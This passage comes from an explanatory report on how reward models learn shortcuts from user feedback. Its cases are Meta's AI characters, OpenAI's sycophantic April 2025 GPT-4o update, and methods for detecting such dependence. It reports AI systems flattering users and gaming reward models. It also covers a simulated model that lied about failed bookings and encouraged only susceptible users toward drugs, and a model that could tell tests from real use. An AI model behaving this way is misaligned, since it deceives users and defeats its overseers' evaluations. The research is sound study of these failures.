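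The experiment therefore shows that hiding a feature from the reward model doesn't stop it from spreading. Measuring how much of the rise came from the history would require a second run with the emojis removed from the history too, which Nie and colleagues don't report.

Meta now cleans the histories as well. A program removes overused phrases, such as "OMG" and "mind blown", from both the example replies and the conversations used in reinforcement learning. Repetitive phrases in live conversations fell by 60%, but it is unclear how much of the drop came from cleaner histories rather than cleaner examples.

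### Meta's safeguards

Meta tracks stylistic features, such as length, emojis and stock phrases, and compares how often each occurs in the replies that annotators chose and in those they rejected. It makes the same comparison for the replies that its reward models accept and reject, and checks whether any feature becomes much more common after a stage of training. It also filters out some pairs of replies that differ too much in length or number of emojis, so that the preference model can't rely on those differences.

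These checks cover only the features on the list. *DynaCF* (2026) finds the same limitation in many remedies for shortcuts in reward models. An automated search can help extend the list. *UNMASK* (2026) describes one that compared chosen and rejected replies in a public benchmark and found known biases, including length, formatting and apologetic refusals, without being told to look for them. But this analysis covered only the data, and a pattern in the data doesn't prove that a particular reward model relies on it. Such patterns also aren't always spurious, since annotators may prefer a longer reply because it contains more of what the user wanted.

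After version 12, Meta also set an upper limit on win rates. A new version's win rate should stay below 65%, and ideally near 60%, because a very high one may mean that the version is exploiting the reward model's errors. Nie and colleagues write that versions 13 to 15 kept to this limit, but version 14 had a win rate of 68.1% on user traffic. That version had the largest gain in breadth of all, and the limit would also have excluded version 11, another of the most successful.

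The gap between the two win rates is a more promising warning sign. It was 27 points for version 12 and at most 11 for any other version. Still, only one of the eight releases clearly failed, and it is easy to find a rule after the fact that would have caught a single failure.

Finally, Meta uses the user-signal models only to help rank candidate replies for its training examples. This limits the damage, because the ranking can only select replies that an existing model already writes. If 5% of candidates end with "good night" and the ranking always favours them, picking the best of four raises their share to 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. But if the next version learns to end replies this way at that rate and Meta repeats the selection, the share reaches 56%. The real effect should be weaker, since user signals are only one part of Meta's ranking. Even so, when Han and colleagues trained their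 assistant over thousands of steps by picking the best of four replies, the share of replies with "bye" almost quadrupled.

### Can engagement validate the safeguards?

Meta's evidence that its safeguards work is the recovery in engagement after version 12. The A/B tests fairly measure how a new version affects engagement over a week. They can also show that a reward model no longer predicts engagement, as they did for version 12.

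Comparisons between versions are much weaker evidence for any single safeguard, because each version combines many changes. Version 14 answered more users in their own language than version 13 did, with the share rising from 58% to 92% for Spanish and from 45% to 90% for Hindi in Roman letters. That change alone could have brought people back. Meta tested some choices separately and found, for example, that training on recent conversations instead of older ones raised depth by 10.6%. Nie and colleagues report no such test of the win-rate ceiling or the feature checks.

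The depth measure can also mislead by itself, because it leaves out inactive users. Suppose 100 heavy users send 100 messages each and 100 light users send 10 each, an average of 55. If a new version drives away all the light users, the average rises to 100 while the total falls from 11,000 messages to 10,000. Breadth would fall too, so Meta needs to read the two measures together.

A more basic problem is that an engagement test can't catch a shortcut that increases engagement. A character that ends every message with "Want to hear a secret?" will get more replies, whether or not people enjoy the conversation. The model that predicts continued chats would score it highly, and depth would probably rise too. Using that model to offset the thumbs-up model's bias against clarifying questions could therefore encourage pointless questions. Needless goodbyes should reduce the number of messages,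 so an engagement test is more likely to catch them.

Longer tests would help with habits that entertain people for a week and then annoy them. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), a reward model that predicted whether a conversation would continue raised 30-day user retention by 12.1%. One that predicted whether users would accept a reply without asking for another version raised it by 24.7%. Reward models based on user signals can therefore improve retention over a month, and the size of the gain depends heavily on the signal.

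But people may return to something that does them no good. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a randomised study that compared AI systems designed to seek a relationship with users and systems designed to avoid one. The relationship-seeking systems slightly improved people's mood at first, but the benefit shrank over repeated sessions, and people's longer-term psychological and social health did not improve. Their attachment to the AI still persisted. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) finds that sustained companionship with an AI predicts less contact with other people and, through that, lower well-being, although the link may not be causal.

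## ChatGPT's April 2025 update: approval as a training signal

In April 2025 OpenAI gave users' ratings a more direct role in training than Meta does. It trained a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on a reward based partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI withdrew this version within days because it flattered people.

OpenAI explained the episode briefly in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and at more length in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It began rolling out the update to ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version praised users too much, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency to affirm what a user believes or feels when a good adviser would object. On Sunday night OpenAI tried to limit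 the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

### What changed, and why the tests missed it

OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, including signals for correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The April update combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change may have contributed to the sycophancy when combined with the others. The company believes the combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably amplified the shift because they sometimes favour agreeable replies.

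An invented example shows how harmless changes could combine in this way. Suppose the main reward gives a correction 1.0 and a flattering reply 0.6, while the thumbs reward gives them 0.3 and 0.9. If the thumbs reward has 20% of the total weight, the correction scores 0.86 and the flattering reply 0.66. The flattering reply scores higher once that weight passes 40%. If two changes each added 15 percentage points to the weight, the correction would still score higher after either one alone. Together they would raise the weight to 50%, where the flattering reply scores 0.75 and the correction 0.65. OpenAI has not published the real weights, and its shorter account describes thumbs feedback as a regular part of how it shapes its models, so outsiders can't tell how much the new reward added.

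Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations looked good, including most of those that tested behaviour. A small A/B test also suggested that users liked the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. None explicitly reported sycophancy, and OpenAI's release checks did not test for it. OpenAI released the update on the strength of the evaluations and A/B test despite the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

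The A/B test was a poor check on this change for the same reason that Meta's engagement tests can miss a habit that raises engagement. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, preferences between two replies, and usage.

### A shortcut or a wrong target?

The argument that OpenAI chose a wrong target has three premises:

1. The thumbs reward told the model to increase approval.
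2. Agreement causes some users to approve. The same person would have been less likely to give a thumbs-up to a reply that corrected her.
3. A feature that causes the outcome is not spurious, even if the designers dislike it.

If all three hold, the model found a true cause of approval, and the mistake was to reward approval.

The argument for a shortcut starts from what the thumbs data was for:

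1. Approval stood in for the quality of the answer. OpenAI considers the signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.
2. Agreement goes with quality in the log, since people are often right and a good reply to a correct claim agrees with it.
3. Agreement doesn't make an answer good, and when the user is mistaken it makes the answer worse.

On these premises, a model that scores agreement highly has learned a shortcut to quality.

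Both arguments can be sound because they concern different outcomes, approval in one and quality in the other. But the claim that agreement causes approval is empirical and could be false. The user's mood might explain both the agreeable replies and the thumbs-ups, as it might with Meta's characters. In that case, agreement would be a shortcut for predicting approval as well as quality.

An experiment could show whether the problem was the reward model or the use of approval as its target. Engineers would take messages that contain a false claim and randomly give some users an agreeing reply and others a correction of similar length and tone. If 12% of users approve of the agreeing reply and 6% approve of the correction, a reward model that favours agreement is predicting approval accurately, and the target is wrong. If 9% approve of each, a reward model that favours agreement has learned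 a shortcut. OpenAI has published no such comparison, no figures from the A/B test, and no results from training the same update without the thumbs reward, which would show how much that reward mattered.

The closest public evidence from real thumbs ratings concerns Anthropic's assistant, Claude. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) classified more than 500,000 rated interactions by whether the assistant might be distorting the user's beliefs, values or actions, for instance by confirming a delusion. Interactions with a moderate or severe risk of this had a higher thumbs-up rate than average. The rate was still above average when users had visibly adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted on the assistant's advice in ways they often regretted. Users evidently don't mark replies down for harm they haven't noticed. The study can't show that agreement caused the approval, because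 nobody knows how the same users would have rated a less agreeable reply.

The evidence from paired judgements is more mixed. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three datasets in which people chose between replies. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose as if they had written the request. Chatbot Arena collects votes from users of a public website, and Community Alignment collects choices from annotators from five countries. The table shows how often the preferred reply was more or less agreeable than the alternative.

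| Dataset | More agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

The preference for agreement was weak and often strongest where agreement was appropriate, as with true factual claims. When users made invalid claims about morality or other people, the gap was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 in Community Alignment. Whether people reward flattery depends heavily on who is judging and what they are judging.

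Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that a model trained on a dataset full of valid claims could learn that agreement is good in general, even if the dataset rewards agreement for good reasons. That would be a shortcut in the strict sense. They did not train a model on the three datasets to test this.

### When optimisation increases agreement

A weak preference can still have a large effect once training optimises for it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model against a reward learned from people's judgements. In the idealised version, training multiplies the original probability of each reply by e^(βr), where r is its reward and β the strength of the optimisation, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Agreement with a false claim increases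 exactly when it has a positive covariance with e^(βr) among the original model's replies. If every reply either agrees or corrects, the change in the probability of agreement is

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z.

Here p is the original probability of agreement, m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over agreeing replies, m₀ is the same average over corrections, and Z is the average over all replies. Agreement therefore becomes more likely if m₁ is greater than m₀. If the original model never agrees with the false claim (p = 0), the probability of agreement stays at zero.

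Suppose a model agrees with a false claim 30% of the time, and that replies that agree get a reward of 1 while corrections get 0. Training raises agreement to 54% with β = 1 and to 76% with β = 2.

Comparing average rewards is enough when optimisation is weak, but strong optimisation gives more weight to rare, very high scores. Suppose corrections always get 1, while agreeing replies get 0 nine times in ten and 4 the rest of the time, an average of 0.4. With β = 0.1, agreement falls slightly, from 30% to 29%. With β = 1, it rises to 50%, because optimisation now strongly favours the few agreeing replies that get 4. A short training run could therefore look safe when a longer one would not be.

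Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap back to the annotators. For each pair of an agreeing reply and a correction, let P be the probability that annotators prefer the agreeing one. If the reward model can reproduce their preferences exactly, the average reward favours agreement whenever the average of

log(P / (1 − P))

is positive. A majority for agreement isn't enough. If annotators choose the agreeing reply 60% of the time in nine pairs but only 1% of the time in a tenth, the average is slightly negative, because the one strong preference outweighs the nine mild ones.

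To see how common the gap is, the researchers took factual questions and added a mistaken belief, such as a wrong answer that the user tentatively suggests. For each question they generated 64 replies that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions.

They then let a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more replies produced more agreement on questions where agreement earned a higher reward, and less on the others. The prediction was nontrivial because the researchers had measured the reward gap on replies from a different model. But the experiment used public reward models and short factual questions, so it supports the mechanism but does not show that it caused the April failure.

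An untested conjecture in the paper is that annotators may favour a reply because they share the user's misconception. This should happen most when the person who wrote the message also rates the answer, which links the theory to thumbs data, since the person who gives a thumbs-up always wrote the message.

The paper also derives the smallest correction that would stop training from increasing agreement with false claims. It subtracts

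λ = max{0, log(m₁ / m₀) / β}

from the reward of every agreeing reply to such a claim. In the example with rewards of 1 and 0, λ is 1, which removes the advantage of agreeing and keeps the share at 30%. The correction does nothing about the 30% that was there already. It also needs a reliable detector of agreement, and Shapira and colleagues have not tested it in training.

### Agreement without thumbs data

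Dropping thumbs data would not necessarily get rid of sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small language model on scores from an AI judge, which followed written instructions to reward values such as supportiveness. The requests for these instructions didn't mention sycophancy, but the instructions for social harmony included rewarding replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each of 20 values, the researchers compared a judge instructed to reward the value with one instructed to reward its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the first kind of judge and 36.9% with the second, and it was higher with the first kind for every value. However, the researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to cause sycophancy. When they chose 20 values at random, some increased inappropriate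 agreement and others reduced it.

Information about the user had a larger effect. OpenAI had noticed that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad increase. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 existing models on 3,298 messages written for invented users. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the extra text was not the cause. The profiles were synthetic and closely matched to the messages, whereas real memories are often incomplete and may have a smaller effect.

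### Different behaviour towards susceptible users

If a model can recognise users who reward flattery, it can flatter only those users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, on the users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket with a tool that always failed. The simulated user couldn't see the failure and disliked hearing about it, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

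In another setting, people told the model about harmful temptations, such as taking drugs. Only 2% of them rewarded encouragement, and the descriptions of these users suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage them and went on giving sensible advice to everyone else. Average approval in this case is

0.98 × approval from other users + 0.02 × approval from susceptible users.

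A model that can tell the groups apart can increase the second term without reducing the first. A smaller share of susceptible users weakens the training signal but does not remove the incentive. These simulations were designed so that encouragement caused approval, so the fault was in the choice of training target. The user descriptions only helped the model predict when encouragement would win approval.

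Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data improved the test scores but hardly reduced the harmful behaviour. Having another model filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking task, though, the trained model stopped lying and began to talk users out of making the booking. Williams and colleagues used no real users and acknowledge that some of their scenarios were unrealistic.

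A later study, *Who's in Charge?*, found signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about one in 300 Claude conversations. Conversations with more vulnerable users were also more likely to carry a risk of distortion. In the tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14% from users who seemed open to it. Current models therefore respond to cues about the user, but neither study shows that they learned this from user feedback.

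*Who's in Charge?* also tested a standard Anthropic reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 replies did not substantially change the share of replies that could distort a user's judgement. The 360 test prompts were artificial, but the result suggests that an ordinary reward model need not copy the bias in raw thumbs data, though this one did little to counteract it.

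*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) replaced simulated users with real participants in the United States, Britain and India. The experiments covered public policy, finance and health. They measured how often a model used manipulative tactics and, separately, whether people's beliefs and decisions changed. This matters because a model can use a tactic that fails, or influence people without using any tactic on the researchers' list.

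### Testing before release

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release checks and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests that use long conversations with simulated users about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance on the chatbot. The simulated user reacts to what the model writes, and the test scores every reply instead of only the last one, so it can detect a model that gives in gradually. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on all three topics. The behaviour these tests measure only partly overlaps with sycophancy, since a model can endorse a bad business plan without making anyone dependent on it.

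OpenAI also reuses conversations in which people reported a factual error to check whether the new model repeats it. This uses feedback to find difficult cases without rewarding the model for pleasing users.

Anthropic relies heavily on an automated audit, in which an AI agent puts the model through simulated situations. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports much less sycophancy than in the previous version but slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Tracking both is sensible because if a test contained only false claims, a model could get a perfect score by disagreeing with everyone. Anthropic also reports that the model can largely distinguish tests from real use, although this has so far had only modest effects on its behaviour.

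Outside researchers have checked some of the results on the products themselves. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that ChatGPT-5 was less sycophantic than ChatGPT-4o and reinforced delusions less, but even updated models still showed both behaviours to a substantial degree. The researchers also tested one model twice through the same developer interface, two months apart, and found that its behaviour had completely reversed. A test before release may therefore be a poor guide to the version people are using a few months later.

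## How the dependence is detected: the tests compared

Engineers usually judge a model by its accuracy on held-out data, which are records from the same log that they set aside before training. This test can detect that a model has memorised individual records, but not that it relies on a shortcut, because the misleading correlation holds in the held-out records too.

Suppose half the items in a shop's log sold. On held-out records, a model that predicts whether an item sold from whether its photograph is sepia is right 90% of the time, and one that uses the item's material is right 80% of the time. An engineer who picks the more accurate model therefore picks the shortcut. If the shop then tints its photographs at random, the sepia model's accuracy falls to 50%. The definition in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* also covers perfect spurious correlations, in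 which case no held-out record can separate the two models.

Noisy labels can make a held-out test even less informative. At Meta, Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair of replies. When they tested a trained preference model against the choice of one randomly chosen annotator, it did no better than an untrained one (both 59.0%). On pairs where all three annotators agreed, the trained model scored 70.9% and the untrained one 66.8%. Requiring agreement removes random errors but not biases that all three annotators share, such as a fondness for emojis.

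Calling a feature a shortcut makes three claims: it predicts the outcome in the log, the model relies on it, and it does not cause the outcome. Tests on the log can check the first claim and tests on the model can check the second, but checking the third usually requires a real-world test.

### Tests on the log

The easiest test is to predict the outcome from one suspect feature alone. In the invented example of Meta's characters, the type of conversation alone predicted thumbs-ups with an AUROC of 0.80, almost as well as a model that also recognised good replies. A high score means that a shortcut is available, but a given model may not use it, and the feature may be a genuine cause. A low score doesn't rule out a shortcut. If students click only on cheap items and everyone else clicks only on expensive ones, price may not predict clicks by itself but may predict them well when combined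 with whether the user is a student.

Engineers can also compare models trained on logs from different policies or periods. If the users are the same but a feature's apparent effect has changed, that effect probably depends on the logging policy. In the example of the toy and the headphones, the headphones lead by 6.5% to 5.5% in a log from a site that ignored parenthood, while the toy leads by 9.1% to 4.5% in a log from a site that used it. Agreement between logs is less conclusive, because all the policies a company has used may share a bias. Periods also differ for reasons unrelated to the policy. For example, more people want toys in December.

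Such a comparison can be hard to interpret, as Meta's preference models show. A model trained on annotators' choices up to September 2024 predicted 72.5% of the choices in that month's batch but only 56–58% in the next three batches, all collected before the end of the year. A model trained on all four batches scored 74–75% on each, so the choices in the four batches were compatible. The early model may have learned a shortcut that didn't carry over, or it may have seen too few replies of the kind that later versions of the chat model wrote.

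A negative control is an outcome that the action cannot have affected. In the shop where the advert did nothing, suppose keen users also bought at a rate of 10% and casual users at 1% in the month before the campaign. Of the people who later saw the advert, 8.2% bought in that earlier month, compared with 2.8% of the others. An advert can't cause purchases before it appears, so the gap must come from differences between the two groups. It is also as large as the gap during the campaign, which suggests that the advert added nothing. The researchers who studied Amazon's recommendations made a similar check by looking for changes in direct visits to the recommended products.

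A negative control that shows no gap is weaker evidence, because the control can miss a relevant difference. eBay spent more on adverts when more people wanted to buy something, and purchases from the previous month might not reveal such short-lived demand. A control also stops working once the analysis adjusts for it. If the shop compares only users with the same purchases last month, the gap in those purchases disappears even if the users differ in other ways.

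Some questions have no answer in a log of actions, however long it is. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove this for a user who repeatedly chooses between options and learns from the results but misjudges some of them. If an option succeeds with probability μ, the probability that she perceives a success is

ν = uμ + v(1 − μ),

where u is the chance that she recognises a success and v the chance that she mistakes a failure for one. With μ = 50%, u = 1 and v = 0.4, ν is 70%. Her choices then follow exactly the same probabilities as those of an unbiased user whose option really succeeds 70% of the time, provided that both start with the same beliefs and choose by the same rule. Nobody who sees only the choices can tell the two users apart better than by guessing. A log that also records returns or complaints contains more information than the proof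 allows for.

Intervening can help detect confirmation bias if the bias depends on what the user already believes. Suppose a user has had 19 successes and one failure with an option, so she expects it to fail 5% of the time. Because of her bias, the probability that she registers a failure is the square of that 5%, or 0.25%. An observer then makes the option fail every time. After 20 failures, an unbiased user with the same history expects success less than half the time and will soon switch. The biased user has only about a 5% chance of having registered any of the failures, so she will probably stay. But the test doesn't work for a user with a fixed bias who never mistakes a failure for a success (v = 0), because she registers the forced failures just as an unbiased user does. Biechy and colleagues leave open whether confirmation bias can ever be detected from choices alone.

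### Tests on the model

Engineers can test whether a model uses a feature by removing it, retraining the model and checking whether accuracy on the log falls. If it does, the feature carried information that the others lacked, which can be true of genuine causes as well as shortcuts. If accuracy doesn't fall, the retrained model may use a substitute, as a pneumonia model could use wheezing in place of asthma.

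Feature-importance scores are meant to summarise a model's reliance on each input as one number, but they are misleading when inputs are correlated. A common method shuffles one input's values between records and measures how much the error grows. Suppose every relevant page in an old search engine's log comes from an old site and every irrelevant page comes from a new one. Relevance r and age a, each scaled to a variance of 1, are equal in every record, and the outcome equals them both. Any model that predicts w₁r + w₂a is perfect on this log if w₁ + w₂ = 1. Shuffling an input with weight w raises the average squared error by 2w².

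| Model's prediction | Importance of relevance | Importance of age |
|---|---|---|
| r | 2 | 0 |
| a | 0 | 2 |
| ½r + ½a | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2r − a | 8 | 2 |

All four models make the same predictions on the log. The scores describe the individual models, so the first row isn't evidence that age doesn't matter in the data. A second training run could produce the model in the next row. Removing either input and retraining doesn't lower accuracy, which makes both look useless. Shuffling also creates records unlike any in the log, such as relevant pages on new sites, so the score partly reflects how a model handles combinations it never trained on.

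A more direct test edits one attribute of an input and holds the rest fixed. This is easy with a site's age but hard with a piece of text. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, developed a method for reward models, which estimates

E[R(x, Y(1)) − R(x, Y(0))].

Here R is the reward, x is the prompt, and Y(1) and Y(0) are versions of the same reply with and without the attribute. Comparing the average rewards of different replies with and without the attribute would mix in the effects of everything else that differs between the two groups. For example, if negative film reviews contain more typos, a penalty for typos will look like a penalty for negativity.

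Asking a language model to rewrite each reply removes most of these differences but introduces unintended changes. GPT-4o, which the researchers used, tends to correct typos even when told to change only the attribute. The researchers therefore rewrite each reply twice, first to change the attribute and then to change it back, and compare the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original.

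The researchers tested the method on an attribute that should make almost no difference, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. One of these began "It wsa great" and got a reward of −7.6. The first rewrite began with "Great" and the second began with "It", but neither had typos and both got −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites shows no difference. Across the whole set, the false penalty for vowels grew under the two simpler methods as the researchers added more typos, but the double rewrite's estimate stayed near zero.

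On leading public reward models, simple averages gave much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than the double rewrite did. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known bias of reward models towards long replies may come mainly from naive measurement. They also tested a reward model designed to correct this bias in an earlier model. It improved on the earlier model by less than the averages implied, and may have started to penalise complexity instead. The double rewrite is also cheap, at about $60 for 25,000 film reviews.

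The proof that the method works assumes that side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. Suppose a language model adds emojis whenever it makes a reply warmer and removes them whenever it makes one colder. The two rewrites then differ in emojis as well as warmth, and the estimate attributes the effect of both to warmth. The proof also assumes that side effects add to the reward separately. That assumption would fail if a reward model penalised typos only in formal replies. Researchers can check the rewrites by reading them, but there is no objective standard for a good rewrite.

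Even a perfect edit shows only what changes the model's score. It does not show whether people prefer the edited reply or how a chat model will behave after training with that score as its reward.

### Finding features that nobody suspected

Someone must suspect a feature before they can test it by removing or editing it. A sparse autoencoder can help find candidates. It splits a model's internal activity into features, only a few of which are active at a time. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) applied this method to seven datasets in which people chose between two replies to the same prompt.

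They first used an existing language model to convert each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one reply's list from the other's. They then trained an autoencoder on these differences for each dataset. It described each pair with 32 possible features, about four of them active. A language model looked at five pairs in which a feature was strongly active and wrote a short description, such as "uses emojis". Another model applied the description to 300 further pairs, and the researchers kept only descriptions that matched the feature's activity. Finally, they estimated how each feature relates to people's choices:

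P(A chosen) = σ(α + βz + γℓ),

where z is the feature's value, ℓ the difference in length between the replies, and α, β and γ are fitted numbers. Including ℓ prevents a feature from getting credit merely because it occurs in longer replies. The table shows some of the results. LMArena is another name for Chatbot Arena, and PRISM collects conversations about values and controversial topics.

| Dataset | Feature of the reply | Change in the chance of being chosen |
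|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 points |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects the question | −14 points |
| HH-RLHF | Gives advice without asking a clarifying question | +7 points |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 points |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points |
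| Reddit | Uses slang or informal language | +7 points |

The result for sustainability looks most like a potential shortcut. Three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, so hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to what the person had asked. A reward model could learn to penalise any mention of it, even in answers to people who ask how to cut their energy use. The preference for advice over clarifying questions resembles the bias that Meta found in its users' thumbs-ups.

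Preferences also conflicted between datasets. Flippant jokes made a reply more likely to win on Reddit and LMArena but less likely in HH-RLHF. Developers often train on several datasets together, so a feature that looks harmless in the mixture may have opposite effects in the individual datasets.

The features capture much of what is predictable in people's choices, but not all of it. Their average AUROC was 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model that read the full text, so the features could miss a shortcut. The researchers excluded questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding. Where annotators had explained their choices, 60% of the explanations matched at least one active feature, compared with 33% for features picked at random from the inactive ones.

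These results are correlations, as Movva and colleagues acknowledge, so they can't establish that a feature influenced anyone's choice. A reward model can learn the correlation anyway. The researchers tested this for refusals on LMArena, where people often preferred a reply that complied with a harmful request. They reversed the recorded choice in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, then trained a reward model on the altered data. Its accuracy on a public safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, and its other scores stayed about the same. This is good evidence that the feature identified the examples responsible for the low safety score. But the original fault was probably a wrong target, since voters seem to have wanted the harmful replies.

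Researchers can also apply the method to a reward model itself. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* describes an autoencoder trained on the internal activity of a 7-billion-parameter preference model to find the features most responsible for its rewards. Engineers could then edit those features in real replies and measure the effect with double rewrites.

### Tests on the world

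Swapping two search results shows how position affects clicks, because the documents stay the same. Serving random results to a slice of traffic extends this test to everything the system can show, and also provides a test set that the old policy didn't select. It doesn't correct for missing ratings. An A/B test measures how a whole new version affects real users, but if that version contains several changes, the test doesn't separate their effects.

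These tests need a lot of users when the outcome is rare. Suppose a shop wants to tell a purchase rate of 1.0% from one of 1.2%. It accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists, and wants an 80% chance (the power) of detecting a real one. The number of users in each arm, or version, of the test is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where 1.96 comes from the 5% level, 0.84 from the 80% power, and p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. This gives 7.84 × 0.021756 / 0.000004, or about 42,600 users per arm. If each arm gets 1% of the users, the shop needs about 4.3 million in total. Meta typically gives each arm 10% of its traffic.

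Because the difference is squared in the sample-size formula, smaller effects require far more users. Telling 1.0% from 1.1% takes about 163,000 users per arm. If a change raises the rate from 1.0% to 1.2% for only a tenth of users, the overall rate rises to 1.02%, and detecting that takes about 3.9 million users per arm. An engineer who already knows which tenth to test needs only 42,600 of them per arm. Tests on the log and the model can therefore make an experiment much smaller by suggesting which users to include.

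A large sample doesn't help if an A/B test measures the wrong thing. Suppose one in ten questions to a chat assistant contains a false belief. The old version always corrects it and gets a thumbs-up 6% of the time, while the new version always agrees and gets one 12% of the time. On all other questions, both versions get 8%. The overall rate rises from 7.8% to 8.4%, which a test with about 32,400 rated replies per arm would probably detect. Random assignment works as it should, and the new version does get more approval. A larger sample would make the company more confident in releasing the new version, even though it gives a wrong answer to every user with a false belief.

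To detect flattery, a test must measure an outcome that flattery can't raise, such as the share of false beliefs that the assistant corrects. At the time of its April 2025 update, OpenAI was researching mirroring and emotional reliance but had not made this work part of its release process. Its safety checks before release focused mostly on harm by malicious users. Hands-on testing, which staff called "vibe checks", came closest to detecting the problem, perhaps because people can notice something odd without a metric for it.

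In five of the seven cases, the problem became clear when someone changed what the system did, for example by switching off adverts or letting a policy drive. In the other two, researchers found the problem in existing records. They found the effect of video length by grouping videos by length, and the sepsis model's failure to give early warning by excluding predictions made after treatment began.

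| Case | What had passed | What exposed the problem | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Accuracy on logged clicks | Showing the same documents in different positions | World |
| Advertising (eBay) | A regression of sales on spending, with controls for region and date | Switching adverts off in some regions | World |
| Short video | Ranking scores based on raw watch time | Comparing watch times across video lengths | Log |
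| Hospital records (Epic's first model) | Scoring all predictions up to discharge | Scoring only predictions made before treatment | Log |
| Driving | Prediction error on held-out drives | Letting the policy drive in a simulator | World (simulated) |
| Meta's characters, version 12 | Reward-model win rate on user traffic | A seven-day A/B test, after a low win rate on internal traffic | World |
| ChatGPT, April 2025 | Offline evaluations and a small A/B test | Public use, after some testers had felt that something was off | World |

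## How the dependence causes failure after deployment, and which remedies hold

A model that relies on a shortcut can work well for years and then fail. This happens when conditions change, when the model's outputs shape its next training data, when optimisation pushes a feature beyond the range in the log, or when people adapt to what the model rewards. Several of the seven cases involve more than one of these causes, but most have a main one.

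Conditions change when a new policy replaces the one that produced the log, or when the population changes. eBay's regression was fitted to data from a period when adverts and demand rose together, so it couldn't predict what would happen when eBay switched the adverts off. A sepsis model that relies on doctors' orders has little information before the first order. A driving policy that repeats the last action fails once it replaces the driver it learned from.

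In web search and short-video feeds, the dependence causes failure mainly through feedback. The old search ranker's placements produce the clicks that train the next ranker. In short-video feeds, favouring long videos fills the log with long views.

Excessive optimisation best explains the failures of version 12 of Meta's characters and ChatGPT's April 2025 update. Suppose logged replies contain up to two compliments, and each compliment raises the chance of a thumbs-up by one percentage point. A reward model that extrapolates this trend linearly will add 20 points for a reply with 20 compliments, although no user has rated such a reply.

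A shortcut can also fail because people adapt to the model. If a shop's ranker favours sepia photographs, sellers will tint theirs, and sepia will soon stop predicting sales. Sellers would have to make better coats to benefit from a ranker that rewards sturdy material, which customers actually want. None of the seven cases depends mainly on people adapting, although creators who upload longer videos because the feed favours them would add to the problem in the video case.

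### A lead that feeds itself

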